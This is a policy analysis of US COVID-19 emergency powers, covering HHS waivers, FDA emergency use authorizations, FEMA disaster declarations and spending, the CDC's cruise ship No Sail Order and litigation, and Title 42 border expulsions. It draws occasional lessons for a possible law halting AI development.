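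The waivers came in stages, some of them after the proclamation. The National Law Review's *HHS Issues Section 1135 Waiver, and CMS Issues Blanket Waivers* (2020) reports that Azar's waiver took effect at 6 p.m. on March 15. That timing fits a statutory rule that the Secretary must notify Congress at least two days before using the power. The agency that runs Medicare had announced a limited set of waivers on March 13, but the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte's *CMS Issues Broad Package of Blanket Waivers Under Section 1135* (2020) dates the broad package to March 30. No statute required this further gap of about two weeks, but officials had to decide which of many rules to suspend, and for whom.

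It is hard to tell how much harm the six weeks did. Trump's proclamation listed 1,645 infected people in 47 states as of March 12, too few to fill the country's hospitals. But the count was surely too low, because few laboratories could test for the virus in February.

### Emergency use authorization and the testing delay

An emergency use authorization (EUA) is permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to use a medical product that it has not approved, or to use an approved one in a new way. It takes three steps:

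1. An official finds that a qualifying emergency or threat exists, as Azar did on February 4.
2. The Secretary declares that circumstances justify the emergency use of a category of products.
3. The FDA reviews each product and authorizes it if the disease is serious or life-threatening and no adequate approved alternative is available. The evidence must make it reasonable to believe that the product may be effective and that its benefits outweigh its risks.

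Ordinary approval requires a "reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness," which takes more evidence and time than an EUA does. An EUA therefore relaxes the requirements for a company that would otherwise need full approval.

But the February declaration also restricted some laboratories. Many hospital and university laboratories design tests for their own patients, and in ordinary times the FDA generally did not make them submit these tests for review. Once the declaration was in force, the FDA expected them to obtain an EUA before using a COVID-19 test on patients.

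The CDC was the first to apply, and the FDA authorized its test on February 4, a day after receiving the complete application. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies To Address the Need* (2022) gives the sequence that followed:

- On February 10, days after the CDC had made the test available to 115 laboratories, it told the FDA that 10 public health laboratories were having trouble with one component. Two days later it reported 26.
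- On February 21 the CDC told the FDA that only seven public health laboratories were using the test. The FDA had assumed that dozens were.
- On February 24 the Association of Public Health Laboratories asked the FDA to let some laboratories use tests they had developed themselves.
- On February 26 the FDA let laboratories run the CDC test without the component that had caused most of the trouble.
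- On February 29 it let qualified laboratories begin testing as soon as they had validated their own test and notified the agency. They then had 15 business days to apply for an EUA.

For those 25 days, the CDC's test was the only one authorized in the country. An FDA official who visited the CDC's laboratories concluded that the design was sound and that contamination during manufacturing had caused the failure.

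The FDA changed its policy on February 29 without a new statute or declaration. It could presumably have adopted the same policy on February 4, so most of the delay caused by the authorization requirement was the agency's choice. The inspector general's report is fairly restrained in its criticism. It faults the FDA for being slow to realize how little testing public health laboratories were doing, and attributes this to the agency's habit of dealing with test developers instead of the laboratories that ran the tests. It also found that many laboratories did not know they could apply for their own EUAs, and that the federal government had no plan in case the CDC's test failed.

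Dropping the requirement earlier would not have removed every obstacle, because developers also needed samples of the virus to check that their tests worked, and most had little access to them until mid- to late March. Of the 226 developers in the inspector general's survey who tried to get validation material, 173 found it at least somewhat challenging. In the week after the FDA changed its policy, only seven laboratories gave notice that they would begin testing, though the number reached 65 by late March and 245 by May 11. The shortage of samples may have contributed to the slow start. The old policy may have contributed too, since a laboratory that expected to wait months for permission had little reason to prepare a test.

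FDA review was also meant to keep problematic tests off the market. On March 16 the agency let developers offer serology tests, which look for antibodies from a past infection, without an emergency use authorization (EUA). By the end of April, 164 commercial serology tests were on the market, some of them problematic, and on May 4 the FDA began requiring their manufacturers to apply for one.

Another policy of March 16 let commercial manufacturers sell diagnostic tests before applying for an EUA, but few did. One manufacturer that did so told the inspector general that insurers would not pay for its test because it lacked formal authorization. Authorization also qualified developers for liability protection under the PREP Act. The FDA's temporary waiver of its own requirement could not make insurers pay or extend that protection.

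### What backdating did

Three of the five declarations took effect before anyone signed them, with quite different results.

Backdating helped hospitals. The Social Security Administration's *Authority to Waive Requirements During National Emergencies* sets out a clause that lets the Secretary make a waiver retroactive to the start of the emergency period. That period exists only while both declarations are in force, so Trump's choice of March 1 set the earliest date Azar could use, and Azar used it. If a hospital had moved a patient to a nursing facility on March 5 after only one day, Medicare could now pay for the nursing facility stay. But a hospital that had kept patients for the required three days that week could not recover the bed space, so the retroactive waiver mostly benefited hospitals that had guessed a waiver was coming.

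Backdating the PREP Act declaration took rights away from people. Someone injured by a covered product on February 20 could have had a good claim against the manufacturer and lost it when Azar signed the declaration in March. Few people can have been in that position, because few COVID-19 products were in use in February. HHS probably chose the date because the FDA authorized the CDC's test that day. HHS (2020) also backdated the first amendment to the declaration, in a notice published on April 15 that extended the immunity to additional products from March 27, the day the law covering them took effect.

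Officials can repair a late declaration this way when it pays people, excuses them or shields them from lawsuits, but not when it orders them to stop an activity, such as training an AI system, because nobody can obey an order before it exists.

### Whether separate declarations helped

A single declaration covering everything would not have told laboratories and hospitals how to use the powers that officials had already released in early 2020. One can read the sequence of declarations as a muddle that caused delay, and Elsea and colleagues observe that the overlap between the three main emergency laws can raise questions about when each applies. But these laboratories and hospitals were unsure how to use powers that were already available. Many laboratories did not know they could apply for an EUA. Even after March 13, hospitals reported "significant" uncertainty about waivers of privacy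 rules and of the duty to examine and stabilize emergency patients, according to the American Hospital Association's *AHA Urges HHS to Clarify EMTALA, HIPAA Waivers*.

Separate declarations formally tied each power to its own finding, but those findings were a weak check. Azar found three times in six weeks that the same virus was a public health emergency, and he was very unlikely to decide differently the second or third time.

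The stronger argument for layering is that each declaration activates only limited powers. Trump's proclamation activated one power, whereas a proclamation before 1976 would have activated them all. He had to publish an order naming the relevant statute before he could call up reservists. Anyone who read the Federal Register could see which powers were in use.

The double requirement in section 1135 is harder to defend, since it made hospitals wait for a second official to confirm what the first had already found. But if a section 319 determination had been enough, a Secretary could have used the long-running opioid emergency to waive Medicare rules for years. Congress could have prevented that more directly, without making hospitals wait for the president, by requiring the Secretary to show that the particular emergency made each waiver necessary.

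## Stafford Act disaster declarations for all fifty states, 2020 to 2023

The nationwide emergency that President Trump declared on March 13, 2020 let FEMA pay for protective measures. Broader Stafford Act aid required major disaster declarations, which a president can issue only at the request of a governor or tribal chief executive. Trump approved New York's request on March 20 and Wyoming's, the last from a state, on April 11. Every state was then under a major disaster declaration at once for the first time, according to KFF Health News' *Historic U.S. First*. The count eventually reached 59, including five territories, the District of Columbia and three tribes, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO 2024), the source of most of the spending figures below.

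### Whether a disease can be a major disaster

No president before Trump had declared a major disaster over an infectious disease (Lee, Lister and colleagues, 2021, *Federal Emergency and Major Disaster Declarations for the COVID-19 Pandemic*). In 2000, President Clinton declared emergencies, not major disasters, over West Nile virus in New York and New Jersey. The Stafford Act's definition of a major disaster does not mention disease, and Congress narrowed an older, broader definition in 1988.

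In his letter of March 13, 2020, Trump invited governors to request disaster declarations, writing that the disaster was of "such severity and magnitude nationwide" that requests might be appropriate. The letter addressed the severity of the damage but did not explain why a virus counts as one of the natural catastrophes covered by the Stafford Act's definition of a major disaster. Nobody in the government had to argue the point, because no governor was going to object.

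The label mattered because it determined which money FEMA could use. The Congressional Research Service's *Disaster Relief Fund State of Play* (2026) explains that since 2012 Congress has in effect divided the Disaster Relief Fund in two. One part pays for major disasters, and a much smaller part, called the base, pays for emergency declarations and most other costs. In fiscal year 2019 Congress put $12 billion into the major disaster part and $558 million into the base. If the pandemic had remained only an "emergency," FEMA would have had to rely on the base until Congress enlarged it.

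Congress later treated the declarations as valid. In December 2020 and again in March 2021, it ordered FEMA to pay under these declarations for the funerals of people who had died of COVID-19, and the second law added $50 billion to the Disaster Relief Fund. Neither law changed the definition of a major disaster. No court appears to have ruled on whether the declarations were valid, and it is hard to see who would have sued, since every state was receiving money and federal courts rarely let taxpayers challenge spending just because they object to it. In another pandemic, a president could cite the practice of 2020 to grant such requests or the statute's text to refuse them.

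### What the declarations paid for

By March 2024 FEMA had obligated, or legally committed itself to pay, $125.3 billion for COVID-19. It had spent more on the pandemic than on any hurricane, including Katrina. The table gives GAO's breakdown.

| Program | Obligated by March 2024 | What it paid for |
|---|---|---|
| Public Assistance | $77.1 billion | Protective equipment, emergency medical care, testing, vaccination sites, temporary hospitals, food, shelter and National Guard deployments |
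| Lost wages assistance | $36.5 billion | A weekly supplement to unemployment benefits |
| Mission assignments | $6.1 billion | Work that FEMA assigned to other federal agencies |
| Funeral assistance | $3.5 billion | Funerals of people who died of COVID-19 |
| Administration | $1.5 billion | FEMA's own staff and other costs |
| Crisis counseling | $0.4 billion | State-run counseling services |

Under Public Assistance, a state, city or nonprofit hospital does the work and then applies to FEMA, which reimburses a share of the costs it finds eligible. GAO does not break the $77.1 billion down further, so it is unclear how much went to masks, nurses or vaccination sites. New York, Texas and California each received commitments of more than $15 billion across all the programs. South Dakota had the smallest total of any state, $59 million, partly because it was the only one that turned down the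 lost wages money.

The federal share of Public Assistance began at 75 percent. The day after taking office in January 2021, President Biden raised it to 100 percent for the National Guard and for reopening schools and other public facilities safely. In February he extended full reimbursement to other eligible work, initially through September 2021, and backdated it to January 20, 2020. Backdating moved the remaining quarter of the bill from state budgets to the federal one, but it came too late to change what states had done in 2020.

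Raising the federal share of costs changed what states requested. FEMA officials told GAO that requests surged after the increase, and officials in one state said they had not applied until then, after using up other funds. The vaccination campaign was expanding at the same time, which must explain some of the surge. Still, the 25 percent state share seems to have delayed some claims for most of a year.

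### The lost wages program

The extra unemployment benefits that Congress enacted in March 2020 ran out at the end of July, and Congress had not agreed on a replacement. On August 8, Trump directed FEMA to spend up to $44 billion from the Disaster Relief Fund on a substitute.

The Stafford Act has an unemployment program for disasters, but it excludes people who qualify for regular unemployment insurance and pays no more than the state's regular benefit. FEMA therefore used the provision for disaster victims' "other needs," which usually pays for expenses such as damaged belongings, dental care and funerals. The president thus relied on a general phrase in a 1974 disaster law to set up a national income program that Congress had not voted for.

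The Lost Wages Assistance program had firmer limits than most emergency measures. It was to end when spending reached $44 billion, when the Disaster Relief Fund's balance fell to $25 billion, when Congress passed a similar benefit, or on December 27, 2020, whichever came first. The money ran short quickly, and the payments covered at most six weeks of unemployment, through September 5. FEMA contributed $300 a week per person. States were supposed to cover a quarter of the cost, but only Kentucky, Montana, Guam and the Northern Mariana Islands paid $400 a week, and the rest paid $300.

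FEMA committed the first money within 11 days of learning of the president's plan. It managed this by sending the money through the states' existing unemployment systems and accepting people's own statements that the pandemic had put them out of work. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, FEMA's parent department, reviewed 21 state agencies that had paid out about $30 billion of the $36.5 billion. DHS OIG's *FEMA Did Not Implement Controls to Prevent More than $3.7 Billion* (2022) divides the improper payments as follows:

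- The states themselves later flagged $3.3 billion as potentially fraudulent. Much of the unemployment fraud of the period involved organized groups using stolen identities.
- Eleven agencies could not produce the required statements for 294,762 people, who had received $403 million.
- Fourteen agencies overpaid 14,801 people by $21.6 million. The most that anyone should have received from FEMA was $1,800, and one person got $30,600.

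The inspector general blamed the improper payments on the quick launch and FEMA's failure to assess the risk of fraud beforehand. But these payments came to about 12 percent of what the 21 agencies paid out, and the unemployment system's improper payment rate was 11 percent before the program existed. Although the two figures are not strictly comparable, they suggest that FEMA mostly inherited a known problem. A slower launch would have helped only if FEMA had used the time to build better checks, and unemployed people would have waited longer for aid.

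### What else the audits found

FEMA usually begins a cost estimate by assessing physical damage in one area. In 2020 it had declarations across the whole country and no physical damage to assess, so it estimated costs from population, case counts and average prices. Its estimate was $17.6 billion after thirty days, $63.8 billion after six months, $122 billion after a year and $171.6 billion by March 2024. Officials told GAO that actual costs had "blown" the first estimate "out of the water." They could not see what states were spending until the applications arrived.

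These errors affected people with no connection to the pandemic response. Congress added about $97 billion to the fund in three relief laws, less than FEMA eventually committed. In August 2023 the balance was so low that FEMA paused new commitments not needed to save or sustain lives, and it did so again in August 2024. Communities rebuilding after earlier storms and fires had to wait, partly because of COVID-19 costs.

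FEMA's rules also kept changing. According to Lee and colleagues, FEMA at first limited aid for medical care, food and shelter to the length of the HHS public health emergency, then dropped that limit. It approved food distribution 30 days at a time and temporary hospitals month by month. Regional officials told GAO that work they had ruled ineligible sometimes became eligible later, so they had to review old applications again.

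Reimbursement also did not increase the supply of scarce goods. After a hurricane, the damaged state can buy or borrow from undamaged ones. But in the spring of 2020, governors complained that they were bidding against one another, and against FEMA, for masks and ventilators. Under the declarations, the federal government would cover at least three quarters of the price for every state, which if anything gave states less reason to hold out for a lower one.

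The largest sums in the audits concern Public Assistance. HSToday's *FEMA's Insufficient Oversight Led to Over $8.1B in Questioned COVID-19 Grant Costs* reports that an inspector general's review of grants from fiscal years 2020 to 2023 questioned $8.1 billion in costs and found that FEMA had committed at least $1.5 billion too much. The excess included a medical staffing grant to one state. *Audit says FEMA mismanaged $9.6B in Covid payments to states* (Frank, 2025) notes that FEMA had not yet determined whether the $8.1 billion was allowable, so some of it may have been proper.

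The same caution applies to the inspector general's 2026 summary of 14 earlier reviews. HSToday's *FEMA COVID-19 Pandemic Response Allowed More Than $13 Billion in Improper Payments* gives the summary's total as more than $13.5 billion spent on ineligible recipients and on unallowable or unsupported costs. The grant review and the lost wages audit together come to $13.3 billion, so the total probably includes much money that FEMA had not checked. Investigators had obtained 303 convictions by April 2026, but only $131 million in restitution. FEMA had not yet carried out 22 of the inspector general's 45 recommendations.

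Funeral assistance had a high error rate but small losses. Roll Call (2022) reported that in one sample, 59 percent of 166 approved applications included ineligible expenses, such as a limousine and a horse and carriage. FEMA had told its staff to reimburse nearly any funeral expense that applicants could verify, a looser rule than it used after other disasters. HSToday reported that the inspector general estimated only $24.4 million in ineligible spending over the program's first five months.

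### Paying the last bills

States could incur eligible costs until May 11, 2023, but the paperwork took years longer. Hagmaier (2024) counted about 15,000 closed projects and 23,000 open ones in an August 2024 memorandum, *INF Public Assistance Extension of Closeout Submission Deadlines for COVID-19 Projects*. FEMA had not yet committed money to 4,700 of the open projects, partly because of its own spending pause. That December, FEMA (2024) again extended the deadline for closeout documents, to June 30, 2025, and promised "flexibilities" to help communities recover their costs.

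In the last two months of fiscal year 2025, FEMA held back $10.9 billion that it had planned to pay 45 states. Frank (2025), in *FEMA canceled $11B in disaster payments to states*, quotes a former FEMA chief of staff who called the move "highly irregular." In its report, FEMA described the money as "shifted to fiscal year 2026," which means a delay rather than a cancellation, but gave no payment date. States that had spent their own money in 2020, relying on a federal promise of repayment, were still waiting for some of it more than five years later.

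Payments resumed. In April 2026 the agency announced another $657 million for states, local governments and health care facilities. The same bulletin, FEMA (2026), put the money recovered from ineligible projects at roughly $8 billion, after reviews for costs that hospitals had already covered with patient revenue. Montgomery County, Maryland, received its last $1.7 million around the start of October 2026, bringing its total to $176.4 million, according to MOCO Feed's *Montgomery County Secures $176.4 Million in FEMA COVID-19 Reimbursements* (2026).

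The final cost is still uncertain. The Congressional Research Service's yearly figures add up to about $138 billion in obligations through September 2025, some $33 billion below the March 2024 lifetime estimate. The difference is not a reliable measure of what FEMA still owes, because the estimate is old and FEMA has since rejected or recovered billions of dollars in claims.

GAO recommended that FEMA write down what it had learned about estimating the cost of a disaster like the COVID-19 pandemic. The Department of Homeland Security refused, and FEMA officials told GAO that they did not expect another pandemic.

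### The governor's request as a check

After a storm, federal officials can use the damage to check a governor's claim that the state cannot cope alone. In April 2020 they had little to check such claims against, and President Trump had already encouraged all governors to apply. When Governor Mark Gordon of Wyoming applied, he said his state "has not reached the dire situations of some states" and that the declaration would help it prepare (Jackson Hole Radio, *Gordon Seeks Major Disaster Declaration*, 2020). Trump approved the request within days.

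Gordon's request was sensible because a declaration itself cost Wyoming nothing, and FEMA would repay most of what the state later had to spend. Every other governor had the same incentive, so the fact that all fifty asked is very weak evidence of how many needed help. Requiring a request was almost useless as a test of need, but it did little harm because the March 13 emergency declaration already covered protective measures while the requests came in.

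The Stafford Act left states free to decline aid. South Dakota could accept a disaster declaration and still refuse the lost wages program. That freedom has some value in a federal system, but it limits what Washington can impose on a state, not what Washington spends. Requiring states to pay 25 percent of the cost restrained spending better, until Biden removed the requirement.

A request requirement would work differently in a law on halting AI development. A governor who requested a halt order against a company in the state would put local jobs and tax revenue at risk, and so might ask too late or not at all.

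The other control on major disaster aid is the president's power to deny requests, which Trump did not use against any state over COVID-19. In his second term he has taken longer to approve disaster aid, and his denials have fallen disproportionately on Democratic-led states, according to an Associated Press analysis in Scripps News' *Blue states hit hardest by Trump disaster aid denials, analysis says* (2026). The Stafford Act permits both approaches because it lets the president decide whether damage is severe enough and does not require him to treat similar requests alike.

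## The CDC No Sail Order and the shutdown of the cruise industry, 2020 to 2022

The Stafford Act declarations funded work that states chose to do. On March 14, 2020, the day after President Trump declared the nationwide emergency, the CDC used a different law to order large cruise ships to stop taking on passengers. The first ships the CDC allowed to carry passengers again could not sail until late June 2021. The order was probably the closest the federal government came during the pandemic to making a whole industry shut down.

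### Section 361 and the quarantine regulations

The CDC relied on section 361 of the Public Health Service Act (42 U.S.C. 264). *Regulations to control communicable diseases* (2019) lets the Surgeon General, with the Secretary's approval, make and enforce regulations that "in his judgment are necessary" to keep communicable diseases from entering the country or spreading between states. The CDC now exercises this power. The statute's next sentence lists examples of what officials may do, including inspecting, fumigating, disinfecting and destroying infected articles, and ends with "other measures". Much of the later litigation concerned whether "other measures" covers anything officials think necessary or only steps similar to the examples.

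Two regulations set the conditions for an order. Under 42 CFR 70.2, the CDC director can act after determining that state and local measures are inadequate to prevent a disease from spreading between states. Under 42 CFR 71.32(b), the director can act against an arriving ship or aircraft if the director reasonably believes that it is or may be infected or contaminated. Neither requires a public health emergency determination, and the CDC's *No Sail Order and Suspension of Further Embarkation* (2020) mentions Secretary Azar's January determination only as background.

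From April 2020, the CDC wrote its orders to end early if the determination expired. This limit was self-imposed and never took effect, because Azar and his successor kept renewing the determination.

### The outbreaks and the industry's own suspension

The Diamond Princess left Yokohama on January 20, 2020. Five days later a passenger with symptoms got off in Hong Kong, where he tested positive. When the ship returned to Japan, the authorities quarantined everyone on board. Of the 3,711 passengers and crew, 712 had confirmed infections, 37 needed intensive care and nine died, according to CDC's *No Sail Order and Suspension of Further Embarkation; Second Modification and Extension* (2020). Two voyages of the Grand Princess from California led to another 159 confirmed cases and eight deaths. Most of the crew and 68 passengers were on both voyages. The federal government quarantined the American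 passengers on four military bases.

On March 13 the Cruise Lines International Association, the main trade group, announced that all its members would suspend cruises from US ports for 30 days. The association represented 95 percent of the industry, according to *State of Florida v. Xavier Becerra, et al* (2021), the opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida in a later lawsuit over the restart. The CDC's order came the next day and exempted any line that had suspended voluntarily, so at first it applied only to the small part of the industry that had not already promised to stop.

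### What the orders required

The March order covered commercial passenger ships that could carry at least 250 people, including crew, on overnight trips. Operators needed federal approval to take on passengers or crew or to change berths, and could let people off only as the Coast Guard directed. They could still load supplies and do whatever was necessary to keep a ship safe and seaworthy.

The CDC director, Robert Redfield, made both findings the regulations required. He made them for cruise ships as a class, without examining each ship, and cited the recent outbreaks as evidence. He described the order as a "necessary pause in operations" during which officials and companies would work out a plan to prevent outbreaks.

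By April it was clear that stopping passenger cruises would not end the outbreaks, because tens of thousands of crew still lived on the ships. The trade association had drafted a plan for handling cases without burdening the government, but the CDC thought it did too little to address care for critically ill people, testing and transport. The renewed order, Federal Register (2020), therefore covered every ship of the relevant size, including those that had stopped voluntarily. It gave each operator seven days to put into effect a plan that provided hospital-level care on board and private transport home for the crew, without drawing on federal, state or local resources.

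| Signed | Due to end | Ships covered | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 14, 2020 | April 13, 2020 | Those that had not suspended voluntarily | Stopped boarding and most operations |
| April 9, effective April 15 | July 24, 2020 | All | Required response plans |
| July 16 | September 30, 2020 | All | Continued the ban |
| September 30 | October 31, 2020 | All | Continued the ban while the CDC reviewed public comments |
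| October 30 | November 1, 2021 | All | Replaced the ban with a staged restart |

Section 361 sets no time limit, so the CDC chose every date in the table. The first order was due to expire on April 13 and the renewal took effect on April 15, which on paper left a day with no order in force. The gap probably made no difference, because nearly all the ships were idle anyway.

### Crew, companies and the cost of stopping

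The cruise lines and governments got more than 250,000 passengers off the ships within weeks, but getting the crew home took much longer. In early April, more than 93,000 crew were on 114 ships in or near US ports. Many were hotel and restaurant staff who were not needed to keep the ships afloat. More than 14,000 were still aboard on July 10.

The CDC's rules were part of the reason crew members were delayed in getting home. To keep infected people off ordinary flights, the agency at first made cruise companies use private transport, and the CDC attributed the delay partly to the cost and shortage of charter flights. It later allowed commercial travel from ships that had gone 28 days without a case and met its rules on crew transfers. On ships with a recent case or a missing weekly report, crew had to stay in their cabins as much as possible when not working. But some countries also refused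 to take back their citizens, which the CDC could not have fixed by relaxing its rules.

In fiscal year 2020, Carnival reported a net loss of $10.2 billion, Royal Caribbean $5.8 billion and Norwegian $4.0 billion. The order can explain only part of these worldwide losses, since the companies had already stopped sailing, many customers would have stayed away, and other countries had closed their ports.

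Neither section 361 nor the orders provided compensation. The April order directed the companies, as operators of foreign-flagged ships, to look after their own crews and not strain American resources. The ships also took up government time. The CDC estimated that its staff had spent 38,000 hours dealing with them by July 10.

### Whether the order prevented infections

There is good evidence that cruises spread the virus in 2020. CDC's *Framework for Conditional Sailing and Initial Phase COVID-19 Testing Requirements* (2020) cites a study estimating that each infected person on the Diamond Princess infected about 15 others before the quarantine, roughly four times the rate early in the Wuhan outbreak. After outbreaks on ships between mid-March and mid-April, health departments had to trace over 11,000 passengers, more than the number of contacts from all flight investigations up to that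 July.

Ships that restarted abroad provide a better comparison, because their operators were trying to prevent outbreaks. CDC's *No Sail Order and Suspension of Further Embarkation; Third Modification and Extension* (2020) describes two July voyages of the MS Roald Amundsen in Norway, after which 41 crew and 21 passengers had confirmed infections. The ship was running at half capacity under new health rules, which the company admitted it had not followed properly. For several other ships, the CDC cited only a single case, or crew who had caught the virus before boarding. The CDC did not report how many voyages had no infections, so its examples show that an outbreak could happen on a half-empty ship, but not how often.

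The order's effect beyond that of the voluntary suspension is much harder to determine. The trade association's members kept extending their suspension, eventually through December 31, 2020, and the CDC justified renewing the order by citing operators who had made no such commitment. The order therefore directly affected only a small fraction of the industry in 2020. It may also have had an indirect effect, since a company is more willing to keep its ships idle if it knows its rivals cannot sail. Nobody can test this with the available data, because the two stoppages began a day apart and ran together for months.

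The order probably constrained companies most in the first half of 2021, when they were pressing to sail again. By then vaccination was making cruises less dangerous.

### A staged restart

When the ban expired, the CDC considered extending it again or letting ships sail without federal oversight. It chose a third course, usually called the Conditional Sailing Order, under which each ship had to qualify separately. The agency hoped this would let careful operators resume sooner. The steps were:

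1. The operator tested its crew regularly and set up testing on board.
2. It got written approval from every port and local health authority on the route. This included agreements on hospital care, quarantine housing and the number of ships in port at once.
3. It ran a simulated voyage with volunteer passengers.
4. It applied for a certificate at least 60 days before the first planned cruise. Senior executives had to sign, and could face prosecution for false statements.
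5. It could then carry paying passengers on trips of up to seven days. If infections passed a threshold set by the CDC, the ship had to return to port and cancel later voyages.

Volunteers on a simulated voyage had to be adults with a medical certificate stating that they were not at high risk. The operator had to warn them in writing that its precautions were "unproven and untested", and could not pay them or promise them a reward. The crew rehearsed meals, entertainment, evacuations and the isolation of sick passengers. Afterwards the operator reported what had gone wrong and how it would fix the problems, and the CDC could require another voyage.

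This was a sensible way to test a precaution before relying on it. But companies could not start, because the CDC did not issue detailed instructions for simulated voyages until May 5, 2021, more than six months after the order. By June 4 it had approved port agreements for 22 ships and scheduled simulated voyages for nine. Only two of an estimated 59 eligible ships had certificates. Both had used an exemption, announced on May 5, for ships on which 98 percent of the crew and 95 percent of the passengers were fully vaccinated.

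The CDC had reason to go slowly in October 2020, because no vaccine was available in the United States and an early restart might have spread the virus during the worst winter of the pandemic. But the order put most of the cost of delay on the companies, whose ships had to stay in port if the CDC's instructions were late. The CDC only had to answer requests for simulated voyages "in a timely manner", and a company that was denied a certificate could appeal only to the CDC director.

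A statute for halting AI development would also have to specify what happens before the tests for restarting exist. An expiration date for the halt would pressure the agency to write the tests, but it could also allow the release of a dangerous system because the agency was slow or because nobody yet knew how to test it. A safer rule would set a deadline for publishing the tests and have a court or Congress decide whether the halt continues if the agency misses it.

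### Florida v. Becerra

Florida sued on April 8, 2021, six days after the CDC issued guidance that the trade association called "largely unworkable". No cruise line joined as a plaintiff, perhaps because every line needed the CDC's approval for its ships. The CDC argued that a state could not challenge an order that regulated ships. Judge Steven Merryday disagreed because Florida was suing over its own financial losses.

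On June 18 he granted a preliminary injunction, finding that Florida was likely to win. He rejected the CDC's reading of section 361 largely on historical grounds. States had done most of the quarantining for about a century, and federal officials later detained particular ships for roughly a disease's incubation period, typically five to 20 days. SCOTUSblog quotes his conclusion that the CDC had never imposed measures "as extensive, disabling, and exclusive" as these.

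The history is convincing evidence that the order was unusual, but weaker evidence of what the statute allows, since officials may have had powers they never needed to use. Waiting out the incubation period also works poorly when crew members without symptoms keep infecting one another.

Merryday's second reason was that the facts had changed. *The Capitolist*, a Florida news site, reports that he faulted the order for relying on "stale data" from before vaccines were available. The Conditional Sailing Order was open to this objection largely because the CDC had set it to last a year. Each No Sail Order had lasted between one month and a little over three, so the CDC had to update its findings regularly. By June 2021, the findings in the Conditional Sailing Order were badly out of date.

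He also objected to the CDC's procedure. Agencies normally have to propose a rule, take comments and respond to them. The CDC collected about 13,000 comments on restarting cruises but never responded to them, claiming that an emergency excused it from the usual process. That excuse was strong in March 2020 but much weaker in October, more than five weeks after the comment period closed. According to the Network for Public Health Law's *State of Florida v. Becerra, et al*, the court sided with Florida on all of its grounds.

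The injunction covered only ships using Florida ports and was due to take effect just after midnight on July 18. At 11:50 p.m. on July 17, a panel of the federal appeals court blocked it by two votes to one and promised to explain later, the Miami Herald reported. Six days later, with no opinions filed, Florida asked the Supreme Court to step in, and at almost the same time the panel withdrew its order. The Eleventh Circuit's *State of Florida v. Secretary, Department of Health and Human Services* (2021) states only that the government had "failed to demonstrate an entitlement to a stay pending appeal". Florida then withdrew its request to the Supreme Court, the ABA Journal noted.

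The CDC's rules became recommendations for ships in Florida but still bound ships elsewhere. Neither appeals court order addressed what section 361 allows. In August 2021 the Supreme Court read the section narrowly when it ended the CDC's nationwide moratorium on evictions.

The companies did not always side with Florida. Norwegian wanted to require proof of vaccination, which a Florida law prohibited, and argued among other things that the CDC's order displaced that law. In *Norwegian Cruise Line Holdings Ltd et al v. Rivkees, M.D* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida granted the company a preliminary injunction in August, but the appeals court vacated it the next year.

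In the fall of 2021 the CDC extended its order for the last time. Its *Temporary Extension & Modification of Framework for Conditional Sailing Order (CSO)* credits the cruise lines with developing workable health protocols. The order expired on January 15, 2022. A voluntary program replaced it, and the CDC ended that program in July.

### Why the CDC could enforce the stop

The CDC had few companies to deal with. By the end of April 2020, seven operators had submitted response plans for 108 ships, about 95 percent of those subject to the order. Agency staff spoke or wrote to cruise lines regularly, often every day. When the CDC checked 11 ships between July and September, it found that they were following the rules.

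The ships were also easy to find and could not operate without ports, so the government could stop a ship that disobeyed by refusing it permission to dock or take on passengers. The law provided criminal penalties, and section 365 of the same Act directs customs and Coast Guard officers to help enforce quarantine rules. The orders also covered ships outside US waters if their operators planned to bring them back while the orders were in force.

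Operators could still move their ships out of US waters. Only 31 of the 108 ships remained there by late September 2020, and some cruise lines had resumed sailing in Europe. The order still served its purpose, because ships that stayed abroad were not bringing infected passengers to US ports.

Most of the industry had stopped sailing before anyone ordered it to, so the first months provide little evidence of whether the CDC could have made unwilling companies comply. The spring of 2021 was a better test because companies wanted to sail. They complained about the rules and threatened to move their ships abroad, but they still waited for certificates.

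An order to halt the training of the largest AI models would have some of the same advantages, because few companies can afford such training and it takes large data centers. It would be much harder to enforce against a model whose weights anyone can download, since people can run copies on their own computers and there is no checkpoint like a port where the government could stop them. Companies moving their training abroad would also be a more serious problem, because people in the United States could use a model trained overseas without it passing through such a checkpoint.

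## Title 42 border expulsions, 2020 to 2023

On March 20, 2020, six days after its No Sail Order stopped cruise ships, the CDC ordered border officers to turn back most migrants who arrived from Canada or Mexico without valid papers. It used section 362 of the Public Health Service Act, which is next to the section it had used for the cruise ships. People called the policy "Title 42" after the part of the U.S. Code that contains section 362 and much other federal health law. The first order was for 30 days, but the policy lasted until May 11, 2023. Long before it ended, two administrations were using it to manage migration.

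### What section 362 lets the government suspend

Under Section 362 (42 U.S.C. 265), an official must find that there is a "serious danger" that a communicable disease in a foreign country will enter the United States, and that people or goods from that country increase the danger so much that public health requires keeping them out. The official can then prohibit "in whole or in part, the introduction of persons and property" from any place the official designates, for as long as the official thinks necessary.

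The power dates from 1893, when Congress feared that immigrant ships would bring cholera from Europe. It belonged to the president until 1944, when Congress gave it to the Surgeon General. The CDC director now exercises it. The government had hardly used it before 2020, though in 1929 President Hoover restricted ships carrying passengers from China and the Philippines because of meningitis.

Congress kept one role for the president under section 362, which is to approve the regulations. But an executive order reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Suspension of entries and imports from designated places* assigns the president's functions under the section to the Secretary of HHS, so the same department both writes and approves the regulations. HHS issued an interim regulation alongside the March 2020 order and finalized it that September in *Control of Communicable Diseases; Foreign Quarantine* (2020).

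The regulation made the first finding, that there is a "serious danger", easy to reach. According to the Federal Register's *Notice of an Amended Order Under Sections 362 and 365* (2026), the term now means the probable arrival of "one or more persons" able to transmit the disease, even if it is already present in the United States. The disease must be on the federal list of those that justify quarantine, but that list includes tuberculosis, which someone is always likely to bring in.

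### How an expulsion differed from a deportation

CDC's *Notice of Order Under Sections 362 and 365* (2020) applied to people of any nationality traveling from Canada or Mexico whom officers would otherwise hold in a shared space at a land border crossing or Border Patrol station. In practice, these were people who lacked proper travel documents or were caught crossing between official entry points. Border officers carried out the expulsions and could return many people to Mexico within hours.

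| | Deportation under immigration law | Expulsion under section 362 |
|---|---|---|
| Asylum | Someone who fears going home can get an interview and then a hearing | No access to asylum |
| Danger of persecution or torture | Officials screen for it before removal | At first, officials considered only torture, and only if the person raised it unprompted |
| Penalty for returning | A removal order usually bars reentry for five years or more | No removal order, so no bar |

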